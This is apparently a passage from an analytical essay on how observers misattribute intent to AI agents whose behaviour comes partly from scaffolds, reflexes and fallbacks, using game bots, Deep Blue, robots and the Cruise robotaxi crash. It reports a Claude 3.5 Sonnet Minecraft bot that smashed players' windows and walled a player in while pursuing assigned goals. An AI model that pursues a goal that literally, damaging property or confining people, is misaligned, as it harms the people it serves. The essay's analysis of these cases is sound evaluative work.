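Habits are the closest human equivalent of defaults, and people allow for them, but often only after a hint. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 people an agent taking the shortest route home from work, either twice or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of participants predicted that the agent would take it after two trips, and 86% predicted this after eight. In an earlier study of people navigating a virtual maze, most participants missed half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that observers expect people to plan more than they do.

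In a follow-up, 51 people read that the commuter might form a habit. They thought he was more likely to miss the shortcut when he had made more trips. Another 33 people read a version that did not mention habits, and their estimates hardly changed with the number of trips.

Participants allowed for habit much more readily when they had a specific reason to. In another story, a new employee hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counterclockwise. People predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counterclockwise. A different group read that he had jammed the door and trapped a colleague. They blamed him less if his doorknobs at home turned counterclockwise (48 out of 100, compared with 69).

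Knowing about the doorknobs at home is like knowing about the hunting reflex. It gives us more reason to expect the mistake from someone who never meant to trap anybody.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of explanation directly. They describe the same system once as a device, which follows a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and once as an agent, which usually picks the best move for some goal. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, then

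P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over a list of possible goals and weighted toward the more plausible ones. M_d is the same kind of average over a list of possible rules.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. Each possible rule determined the triangle's next move from its last move and what was in front of it, which allows more than a hundred trillion rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 12 in a million under the goals and 13 in a billion under the rules, so the formula gives a 99.9% probability that the triangle was an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds favored the rules by more than a hundred million to one. The formula also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as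 a device, although an observer might well have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

This method is limited for anyone who suspects a hidden default because it treats the whole system as a single unit. A Minecraft bot that uses Mineflayer-pathfinder will take efficient routes to its target, so the method would probably classify the bot as an agent even if a fixed rule had picked the target and the model had done nothing.

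The answer also depends on what the observer knows beforehand, which is why Orseau and colleagues call it a subjective probability. The straight path seemed unlikely to come from a device partly because the method divided its weight among so many rules. If the observer already knew of a rule that always produces this path, and gave it 1% of the weight among the devices, M_d would be at least 0.01 and the answer would change to a 99.9% probability of a device.

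### Why behavior does not settle the goal

Inverse planning and the agent half of the balloon calculation both assume that an agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some such assumption is unavoidable. They split an agent into a reward function, which records how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. They then suppose that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, or what it would do in every possible situation.

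Even this is not enough, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

Three accounts therefore fit everything the bot will ever do. The first is that it values nothing and its behavior is fixed. The second is that it values doing exactly what it does at each moment and succeeds perfectly. The third is that it hates doing exactly that and always picks the worst option by its own standards. The first account is a fair description of a default.

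Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't help, because strange accounts like these are among the shortest to write as computer programs. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little length, so "it wants beef and hunts sensibly" is about as simple as "it wants to avoid beef and gets everything backwards".

This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. It assumes a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, and the claim that the sensible account is more complex than the strange ones is a conjecture. Still, people often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone.

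Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One example is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so an observer can't distinguish a search for cheese from random wandering. They also ask how an observer could tell whether a mouse's goal is to eat this cheese, to eat any cheese, or not to be hungry.

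These results do not undermine the 16% and 91% figures, because the observer can find out, without deciding what the bot wants, whether it still kills cows with the reflex off. The results do limit what the observer can then say about the bot's aim.

### What the mechanism adds

Observers of software, however, can sometimes look inside it. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge covers only what a system does in each situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, but without labels, like source code in which random strings have replaced all the names. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that explain what each part does, such as "beliefs" or "preferences".

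Many algorithms produce the same behavior, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. The post argues that preferring simplicity works well for choosing an algorithm but badly for choosing the labels, for much the same reason as before.

The reply is strong for hidden defaults because people wrote the scaffold and usually named its parts. Someone can find a hunting mode in MINDcraft's code, see that it is on and check what it does, without inferring a reward function for it. They then know what triggers it and that it can kill a cow without the model. They can also realistically estimate how often it fires, which was the missing number in the worked example.

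The reply is weaker for the model because its billions of learned numbers are unlabeled. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that access to internal states can separate two hypotheses that predict the same behavior if they involve different internal computations, but that current tools may not be good enough to guarantee this.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, on navigating a grid. Some grids had a key but no door to open. In those grids, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward it. This behavior alone doesn't show whether the model was pursuing the key as a goal or following a habit learned from training text in which keys matter.

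The researchers also trained probes, small programs designed to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. This is good evidence that the model was using information about the task, but calling any of it a goal requires an assumption about what goals look like inside a model.

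### Testing for intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that observers can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if Alice were going to lose her car anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

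The observer could apply this test to the bot by filling its chest with beef. A model that hunts for food should stop, while a reflex that fires at any nearby cow will carry on. But the test can go wrong in both directions. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioral definition matches the agent's own reasons if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it adapts as well as possible when circumstances change. A model that adapts less well might be hunting for food and still carry on when the chest is full. And a reflex programmed to fire only when food was low would stop, just as a reasoning model would.

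The bot also might not know about the beef. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers are often unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two could explain the same act. A log of the model's input would help here by showing whether the scaffold had included a description of the chest's contents.

Other definitions score a system's behavior as a whole. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari, who treat intentionality as a profile of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Their test includes whether a system keeps to its goal when someone tries to redirect it. MINDcraft's goal command keeps prompting the model to work toward a goal, so the same model would probably score higher with the command on than with it off.

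## Checking game-playing programs for built-in behavior

Games are a good place to practice looking for defaults because the rules are public, an investigator can often replay the same situation, and many bots run on code that anyone can read. People have still misread game-playing programs for decades, most famously in a case involving a fallback routine.

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov won the first game. On the 44th move of that game, with its position already lost, Deep Blue moved a rook to the far end of the board for no obvious reason. Its operators resigned a move later.

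Nate Silver, in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), reports an explanation from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers. A bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it used its last resort, picking one at random. The team had seen the bug in a test game earlier that year and thought they had fixed it. They repaired it the next day.

Silver also tells a story about how Kasparov interpreted the move. That night Kasparov and his team looked at a more natural rook move and found that it lost too, but only after a very long sequence. Kasparov supposedly concluded that Deep Blue had calculated this loss 20 or more moves ahead and so rejected the rook move. If so, he mistook a random move for the result of very deep calculation.

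Kasparov suspected human help because of a move in the second game. Deep Blue could have used its queen to go after pawns, as computers of the time usually would, but it made a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with almost no active play. Kasparov lost and later hinted that a person had intervened, which IBM denied. People retelling the story often merge this move with the random rook move from the first game, and so describe the random move as the one that looked human. But Campbell's bug concerns only the rook move, and the bishop move can be explained without a bug.

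The evidence for the bug is better than the evidence for its effect on Kasparov. Campbell was in a position to know what the program had done, although he was speaking 15 years later. He could not know what Kasparov was thinking, and Kasparov has denied that anxiety about the machine's strange play explains his poor performance in the second game. Analysts using modern chess engines have also questioned whether the rook move needs a special explanation. Deep Blue was already losing, so its choice among 25 legal moves made little difference. The position on the board is not enough to show that the move was random. A log entry showing that the search had returned nothing would be much better evidence.

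### Enemies designed to look clever

Designers of commercial games often want players to see more purpose in an enemy than its code contains, whereas nobody at IBM wanted the rook move to look profound.

The soldiers in the 2005 shooting game F.E.A.R. are known for their teamwork. Jeff Orkin, who worked on them, explains in *Three States and a Plan* (2006) how much of that teamwork was programmed. Each soldier has a planner that chooses a series of actions, such as getting to cover and then shooting, to reach a goal. A separate part of the program gives squads a few simple joint behaviors, such as one soldier advancing while the others fire, but it has no routine for surrounding the player. A soldier heading for the nearest safe cover may run around the player's side, which looks like a flanking maneuver.

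The soldiers' spoken lines strengthen the impression. When a soldier is stuck in a bad position, another may order him to move, and he answers that he has nowhere to go. The program had already detected that he was stuck, and it plays the exchange to explain to the player why he isn't moving. A lone survivor may call for reinforcements, but the call summons nobody. The player soon meets more soldiers and assumes that they came in response, when in fact a level designer put them there. A player who used the dialogue to work out how the soldiers make decisions would get the wrong answer.

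Changing a single number can change how intelligent an enemy seems. Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer of the game studio Bungie describe playtests of the shooting game Halo in *The Illusion of Intelligence* (2002). In these tests, 8% of players called one version of the enemies very intelligent, while 43% said the same of a tougher version that used the same decision-making code. One likely reason is that an enemy that survives longer has more time to dodge, hide and shoot back while the player is watching. Anyone comparing two AI agents in a game should therefore check that both have the same health, speed and weapons.

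### What units do without orders

In strategy games, a player may control a hundred units and cannot give them all orders at once, so the game has rules for units with no orders. An idle worker usually stands still. In StarCraft, an idle soldier attacks enemies that come close and may chase them, but a soldier ordered to hold position shoots without chasing. Age of Empires II lets players choose a stance for military units, from aggressive to not attacking at all. In games built on the open-source Spring engine, players can set a unit to hold fire, return fire or fire at will.

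If a language model playing the game takes ten seconds to answer, these rules make its army fight back against an ambush in the meantime. An observer may then praise the model for a quick defense it never ordered. In a test of how aggressive a model is, an idle unit might chase an enemy scout over a border and start a battle, so an evaluator who counted attacks would partly be measuring the stance setting. Inaction is just as ambiguous, because a unit that stands still during a battle may have an order to hold or no order at all.

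### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Minecraft

Minecraft bots combine all of these things with a language model that can talk about what they are doing.

In October 2024, the X user @repligate described what happened when a group of players added two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus, to their Minecraft server. Micael copied the account to a web forum in *AI trying to play Minecraft*. Opus was harmless and often role-played in the chat instead of doing anything in the game. Sonnet "had no chill". Given a goal such as finding gold, it pursued it so single-mindedly that the other players mostly knew it from the holes it left in the landscape.

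It also smashed the windows of the players' house to get in and out. When the players asked it to protect them, it teleported from one to the next every few seconds and killed any monsters it found. Finally, it tried to wall repligate in. Repligate called this the closest thing in real life to the catastrophe the philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about, in which a machine pursues a goal at the expense of everything else.

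This is a careful description by someone who was there, and repligate says that the group used MINDcraft, so it can be checked. But it includes no log, settings or version number, and the available documentation comes from around the same time and later. One copy of the route planner's documentation is from May 2024, a copy of MINDcraft's README file is from November 2024, and the fullest list of MINDcraft's automatic behaviors is from a later build. The explanations below are therefore the most likely ones for each act, and the exact code and settings from that server could show that parts of them are wrong.

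Much of what a MINDcraft bot does comes from built-in code rather than directly from the model's output. White and colleagues list 47 commands that the model can use. One of them lets the model give a player named Randy four oak logs by writing a single line. The software then finds Randy, walks the bot over to him, finds the logs in the bot's inventory and drops them. An observer sees four steps, but the model chose only the command that started them.

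Some commands also include a choice that the model may not account for. The command for collecting blocks takes the nearest ones of the requested type. If a player who lives in an oak-log house asks for oak, the nearest log could be in the wall of the house. The command would then take that log, even though the model specified only the type of block.

MINDcraft also has background reflexes called modes. Lemonade's *Mindcraft*, the setup guide with the ready-made configuration file, lists ten of them: self-preservation, unstuck, cowardice, self-defense, hunting, item collecting, torch placing, elbow room, idle staring and cheat. In that build, the scaffold also lists the active modes in the model's prompt, but only by name.

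### The windows

Repligate noticed that Sonnet never used the door or made a hole in a wall, and guessed that going through the windows was "the least-action path". The route planner's default settings make this plausible. According to the documentation for *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, the planner may break blocks at an additional cost of 1. A separate setting for opening things is off by default, applies only to fence gates, and is described in the documentation as "known to be buggy". A planner with these settings would treat a closed door as an obstacle. Its list of blocks it must not break includes chests but not windows, so the bot could break into the house through a window and leave the chest inside untouched.

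These settings explain why the bot would break in, but not why it would always choose glass, because the documented setting doesn't distinguish between materials. The bot may choose glass because it breaks much faster in Minecraft than wooden planks or stone, so a planner that accounted for digging time would usually prefer a window. The location of the windows and the tools the bot was carrying could also matter.

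The explanation is still a conjecture, but it fits repligate's observation that Sonnet broke the windows every time, as a fixed rule would. The easiest way to confirm it would be to build a copy of the house, send the bot to the chest with no model attached, and see whether it goes through the window. A second run with digging switched off would show whether that setting was responsible.

If the conjecture is right, a player's request started the trip, Sonnet chose to take things to the chest, and the planner routed it through the window, breaking the glass. There is no sign that Sonnet wanted to break windows. White and colleagues explain that a model on MINDcraft has to ask for most information about its surroundings, so Sonnet may not even have known that the windows were broken. The evidence would change if a log showed that Sonnet had kept using the same command after somebody complained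 about the windows.

The operator could have prevented the damage with the planner's "exclusion areas", which add to the cost of breaking particular blocks. A cost of 100 rules out the move. But people wouldn't think to protect their house from the planner unless they already knew that it breaks blocks.

The holes in the landscape are easier to explain. The players had asked for gold, which is underground, so any bot would have had to dig for it. The planner may also have dug some of the holes to get from place to place. Sonnet probably chose to keep mining, but it may not have decided to leave the holes open, since they would stay open unless it decided to fill them.

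### Killing monsters

Repligate was impressed that Sonnet noticed monsters and killed them within seconds. That speed is a reason to suspect a built-in reflex, because a language model has to receive a prompt, write an answer and wait for the software to carry it out. Lemonade found that MINDcraft sent the model more than 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) even for a simple command. MINDcraft's self-defense mode attacks nearby enemies without waiting for the model to respond.

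The self-defense mode can't explain all of the bot's behavior, because it doesn't send the bot to other players. Most likely, the players' request for protection started the patrol, Sonnet chose to go from player to player, and the self-defense mode did at least some of the killing once a monster was close. Sonnet could also have ordered kills with the attack command or written its own code to carry them out.

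Whether Sonnet or MINDcraft's reflex killed the monsters makes little difference to judging Sonnet's goal in this case. The players had asked for protection, killing monsters is an ordinary way to provide it, and repligate reports that Sonnet scanned for threats. But it does matter for measuring Sonnet's skill or its readiness to use violence. If the reflex did the killing, the fast reactions were MINDcraft's, and a much weaker model in the same place would have seemed equally deadly.

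### Teleporting

A bot that teleports to a player's side every few seconds is unnerving, but it can only do this if the people running the server have allowed it. Minecraft normally restricts the teleport command to players with special permission, so they must have given that permission to the bot or to everyone.

The choice to teleport rather than walk may also have come from the software. In later builds of MINDcraft, cheat mode makes the bot teleport when the model tells it to go somewhere. If that mode was on, Sonnet could have asked to go to a player, and the scaffold would have teleported the bot instead of making it walk. Lemonade's ready-made file turns cheat mode on.

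The broken windows complicate this explanation, because a bot that teleports to a chest doesn't have to break into the house. The settings may have changed between the search for gold and the request for protection, or Sonnet may have used the teleport command in code it wrote. Repligate mentions a time before the group let Sonnet run "unsafe" code and a later routine that teleported, but doesn't say when the teleporting began.

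Whichever explanation is right, the constant visits are better evidence of Sonnet's intent than the way it traveled. Sonnet had several people to protect and checked on each of them in turn, which is a sensible plan and would have looked less sinister if it had walked between them.

### Walling a player in

The wall, by contrast, came from a routine Sonnet wrote when someone told it to protect repligate in particular. The routine teleported Sonnet to repligate, scanned for threats and placed blocks all around. Repligate at first thought it was an attack and tried to run away, but the code adjusted to repligate's new location.

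None of the ten modes has a name that suggests building a barrier around a player. The route planner does place blocks, for instance to build a pillar to climb, but this wouldn't produce a barrier that follows somebody. Code writing is not a default either. According to MINDcraft's README, *Mindcraft*, it is off unless the operator changes the "allow_insecure_coding" setting. So the operator enabled code writing, a player gave Sonnet the instruction, and Sonnet chose the wall.

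Sonnet was probably pursuing the aim it had been given. It answered the instruction with "Understood", and a wall does keep monsters away. Someone could test this by giving Sonnet the same instruction in a world with monsters turned off and telling it so. If it still built the wall, safety would be a less convincing explanation.

The chase is weaker evidence about Sonnet than it seems. If the routine looked up repligate's position each time it ran, Sonnet made one decision and the code kept carrying it out, though to repligate it must have felt as though Sonnet was deciding again and again to catch a fleeing player. After that decision, the routine worked much like a default, except that Sonnet had written it, so the chase is still evidence of one choice by Sonnet.

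That was still a bad choice. A human bodyguard who walled in a client would have misunderstood the job, even with good intentions. Sonnet either did not consider that repligate might want to move around or gave it too little weight. This act is the strongest support in the account for repligate's worry about a machine that takes its goal too far, and no default in the documentation explains it.

### Sonnet's manner

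Repligate's alarm came partly from Sonnet's tone, its persistence and its habit of talking to software. The scaffold contributed to all of these.

White et al. and Lemonade both reproduce the instructions that MINDcraft gives its models, which tell them to be very brief, not to refuse requests and to use commands immediately. The wording is the same in both, so some version of it was probably in use in October 2024, although operators can edit it. A model that follows these instructions will sound curt and get straight to work. MINDcraft's goal command would make it seem even more relentless.

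Sonnet also wrote self-critical notes in what repligate calls its diary, and changed its approach when something failed. The diary may be MINDcraft's memory feature, which prompts the model to summarize what has happened so far. In the version that White and colleagues tested, it does this every 15 steps. When they removed the memory, the success rate of Meta's Llama 70B on crafting tasks fell from 36% to 12%. If the diary was this feature, the scaffold determined when Sonnet reflected on its work, but Sonnet chose what to write and whether to act on it.

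Sonnet would reply to command output with remarks like "Thanks for the stats". Repligate thought that Sonnet did not seem to distinguish between living and lifeless things. A simpler explanation is that the output may have reached Sonnet as one side of a conversation. In the exchange that Lemonade prints, the scaffold sends the model a message of its own where a person's would normally go, with "SYSTEM" in front. If command output arrived the same way, Sonnet's thanks would show little about what it took to be alive.

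The best evidence that Sonnet's character mattered is that Opus spent its time chatting, though it was on the same server and, as far as the account shows, used the same software. If the instructions and the goal command had been enough to produce a ruthless agent, Opus should have been ruthless too. The players may have given the two models different requests or settings, and only one person described the result, but the comparison is still a reason to attribute much of Sonnet's focus to the model.

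White and colleagues' tests support part of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o and Llama 70B at cooking, crafting and construction when all three used the same scaffold, MINDcraft, so its effectiveness did not come from the scaffold alone. The tests did not measure whether it was considerate.

### Greetings, silences and stares

Less dramatic acts can mislead an observer just as easily. A MINDcraft bot may say hello when it joins a game, which looks friendly. In the logs from White and colleagues and from Lemonade, the scaffold starts the conversation with an instruction for the model to respond with "hello world" and its name. The idle staring mode turns the bot's head toward whoever is nearby, and the elbow room mode makes it step away from people who stand too close. A player could easily mistake the staring for curiosity and the stepping away for discomfort, when the model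 may have done nothing.

The scaffold can also cause a bot's silence. When two bots are talking and both are busy with a task, MINDcraft pauses the conversation until they have finished. If only one is busy, it slows the conversation. A bot that seems to be ignoring its partner may not have had a chance to reply. But it may also have chosen to say nothing, since the instructions tell the model to answer with a single tab character if it has nothing to say or do.

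One of White and colleagues' logs contains a blank message like the one that made ChatGPT seem to write first. Two bots, Andy and Jill, are making mushroom stew, and Jill finds a mushroom they need. Andy then sends the blank message, and Jill picks the mushroom. The message gave the model another turn, which it used sensibly. An observer would think Jill had taken the initiative, and would be partly right, because nobody had told Jill to pick the mushroom at that moment.

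Setup mistakes also produce odd behavior. The README warns that if the name in the bot's settings differs from the name on its Minecraft account, the bot will "spam talk to itself". This would look like a mental breakdown to a player who didn't know about the mismatch.

Apparent sabotage is harder to explain. White and colleagues describe a construction task in which one bot laid a layer of stone and the others destroyed all of it. They list this as a failure but do not say which commands caused it. The other models may have treated the stone as a mistake, or had no information that a teammate had placed it. The route planner may also have dug through some of it while moving a bot elsewhere. A log of commands would quickly separate this last explanation from the others, because a bot that was only passing through would have been ordered to move, not to collect stone.

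### How much switching off the modes achieves

Researchers who want to measure the model can turn off some built-in behaviors before testing. The Minecraft building test *MineCEraft* (2026) turned off nine optional behaviors, including self-preservation and idle staring. With these off, if a bot runs away from a zombie or puts down a torch, the model is much more likely to be the cause.

In the same test, the software still placed and removed blocks instantly through a Minecraft command, so the bots did not have to walk to each spot and place them by hand. This is reasonable for a test of design, since it saves time and keeps a clumsy route planner from spoiling a good building. However, the speed of construction is not evidence of the model's ability, and people who watched a video of the test without this explanation would think the models built extremely fast.

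Versions of the same platform can also behave differently. *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a test of whether models understand social situations, describes MINDcraft as designed mainly for a single agent that relies on human instructions. The researchers modified it so that several agents could interact without a person directing them. White and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which agents can start conversations with each other and keep working on a goal by themselves. An unprompted act would be surprising in the single-agent version, but the scaffold White and colleagues describe provides for such acts.

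Even a settings file may not show what actually ran. Lemonade's guide tells readers to name their bot Andy and turn cowardice off, but the log on the same page is from a bot named LLama with cowardice on. The log probably comes from a run with an earlier file, but an investigator who relied on the file in the guide would still be wrong about that run.

### A checklist for a game test

An evaluator who sees a bot do something striking can check the following before deciding what it shows about the model:

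- **Version and settings.** Record the exact version of the game, the scaffold and the route planner, and get the settings from the run itself. A README or a sample file shows only what they might have been.
- **The last input.** Find out what the model received just before the act. It may have been a player's request, an automatic prompt, the output of a command or an empty message.
- **The model's output.** Look for a command or a piece of code that matches the act. If there is none, a reflex or a no-order rule probably produced it.
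- **Choices inside the command.** Check whether the command picked the target or the route. "Nearest block" and "may dig" are the ones to look for first in Minecraft.
- **Timing.** Compare how fast the bot reacted with how long the model takes to answer. A reaction that is faster than the model must come from something already running, which could be a reflex or code that the model wrote earlier.
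- **Special powers.** List any permission to teleport, place blocks instantly or run code, and find out who granted it. Check health and weapons as well, since tougher characters seem smarter.
- **What the model could see.** Confirm that it had information about the damage before treating the damage as something it accepted.
- **A rerun.** Restore the same saved world and change one thing at a time: switch off a mode, forbid digging, or swap in another model. A null agent, which does nothing or acts at random in the model's place, will show what the game and scaffold do without it.

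## Checking robots and vehicles for fallback routines

Unlike a game program, which can pause or resign when it can't find a move, a physical machine often has no neutral option. A drone that loses its radio signal is still in the air, and a car that loses track of its position may be moving at 60 miles an hour. Even switching off has consequences. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, a distributor's guide to a Chinese humanoid robot, warns that the H1 will fall if either battery runs out. The robot's emergency stop leaves the joints resisting movement, so it sinks slowly to the ground.

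Engineers therefore have to choose in advance what the machine will do when it can't operate normally. When this happens, bystanders see a large object suddenly change its behavior, and they rarely know which signal it has lost.

### What machines do when something fails

Most camera drones have a lost-link routine, which runs when the signal from the pilot's controller disappears. A drone with rotors that runs ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, will usually climb to a preset height (15 meters unless the owner changes it), fly back to its recorded home point, hover for a few seconds and land. If it has no position fix, it lands where it is. If the pilot launched it from a moving boat, the drone may head for the empty patch of sea where it took off.

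A fallback routine can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost contact with its operators and strayed into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy blamed a software problem that had kept the aircraft from turning back as programmed. Anyone tracking it on radar would have seen a military drone heading toward the capital.

A legged robot's balance controller is closer to a background reflex than to a fallback, because it runs all the time. It reads the body's tilt and joint angles many times a second and sends the motors commands meant to keep the robot upright. In standing mode, the H1 stands still while the joystick is at zero, but it starts stepping on its own if something disturbs its balance. If someone pulls on the robot, it may step toward them.

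This works only if the feet can push against something. When the robot leans, the controller commands a push that should tip the body back. With the feet in the air, the push has little effect, the tilt remains, and the controller may command bigger and bigger movements. The H1 manual tells operators to lower a hanging robot until its feet touch the ground before starting the walking program. AgiBot's *Startup Guide*, for a different humanoid, has a similar step.

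Automated cars have the most formal rules for fallbacks. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses "fallback" for what happens when the system can't continue driving normally. The fallback may end in a minimal risk condition. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) gives J3016's definition of this term as a condition to which a user or the system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed.

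The car gets there by performing a minimal risk maneuver, which ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) standardizes. The system must first recognize that it can't go on, then choose a type of maneuver that the situation allows and carry it out. The two simplest types are stopping in a straight line and stopping within the lane.

The right fallback depends on the circumstances. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front sensor might stop immediately. Some systems also ask a human to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a Level 3 system, which needs a person ready to intervene, may still pull over by itself if the shoulder next to it is clear.

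The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, a minimal risk condition is only a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

### The Cruise collision

Koopman's paper is about a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, involving a car that belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. The car had nobody on board and no remote supervisor watching continuously. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and Koopman combined their timelines.

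The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. While she was in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in front of the robotaxi.

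The robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had braked when she entered its lane. It sent its brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Fortune (2024) reported that it stopped "after detecting the person", but it last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. It braked because something was in the road ahead.

The collision detector then recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the woman and the left front wheel had run over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started a minimal risk maneuver and pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

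The car might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her body resisted its motion and one wheel began to spin. The software detected the slipping wheel, entered a degraded mode and slowed the car to a halt. The car never identified a person underneath, though a witness could easily have concluded that it had finally noticed her.

Exponent attributed the pull-over to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense of a part breaking or a program departing from its design. The fallback ran as designed, but it relied on a false description of the crash.

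Regulators were at least as concerned about what Cruise had told them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, even though transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part.

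Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that both Cruise and GM were clients of the firm, so that finding needs some caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The technical findings are more reliable, since they rest on the car's recorded data and reflect badly on the company that paid for them. Cruise also acted on them in November 2023, when it recalled the software in its 950 cars because the collision detector could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. News stories are a poor substitute for the findings. Dan Luu read five stories about the Quinn Emanuel report, then skimmed the report itself, and thought four of the writers had probably not read it.

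### What "the car decided" can mean

In a narrow sense, the car did decide to pull over. Its software could also have kept it where it was, and it selected a response based on how it had classified the crash. If it had classified the crash correctly, it would probably have stayed put.

But the car did not decide to drag anyone. The software had no record of a person underneath, so it could not have weighed her safety against anything else. By Ward and colleagues' test of intent, the car also did not intend to drag her, because it would have pulled over in the same way with nobody underneath. The engineers designed the maneuver to get a stopped car out of traffic. Remote staff didn't choose it, because the car was already pulling over when they connected.

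The fallback explains only part of the crash. Before any fallback started, the car sped up toward a woman in a crosswalk and braked late. Its everyday driving software did both, so these actions are better evidence than the fallback is of how the car would have behaved around the next pedestrian. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. Some Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical", but Exponent accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

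The phrase "the car decided" is accurate about the pull-over but misleading about the dragging. It is most useful for describing the seconds before the impact, which got less attention than the pull-over or the dragging.

### A robot that seemed to attack

There is much less evidence about the best-known robot "attack" of 2025. A video that spread in early May shows a humanoid, apparently a Unitree H1, hanging from a small crane near two men. It suddenly starts thrashing, knocks a computer monitor to the floor and makes the men back away. *Humanoid robot goes on 'attack' in chilling viral video* (Schmidbauer, 2025) puts the word in quotation marks, while *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) presents the attack as fact.

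The OECD's database of AI incidents, which has AI-generated summaries, contains two entries that appear to describe this one video. The robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer" in OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) and is "attempting to free itself" in OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025). A researcher counting entries might record two attacks, one with an escape attempt.

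The usual technical explanation is that the tether upset the robot's balance controller, which registered a fall and tried to correct it. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* traces this explanation to a YouTube channel called Chris Wabs, without confirmation from Unitree. heise online's *Malfunction* instead suggests an error in the code and says engineers commonly hang robots up for tests. If so, hanging can't be the whole cause, because robots would often thrash during tests. Somebody must also have run the wrong program or started the right one at the wrong time.

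A second video makes the balance explanation more plausible. In July 2025 another H1 thrashed on a crane until the whole apparatus fell over. The robot belonged to REK, a robot combat company, whose "chief robot fighter", Cix Liv, said that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". His account admits a mistake by the robot's owner and matches the H1 manual. But Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, cautions that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some people suspected a publicity stunt. The clip also shows a different robot, so it can't establish what happened in May.

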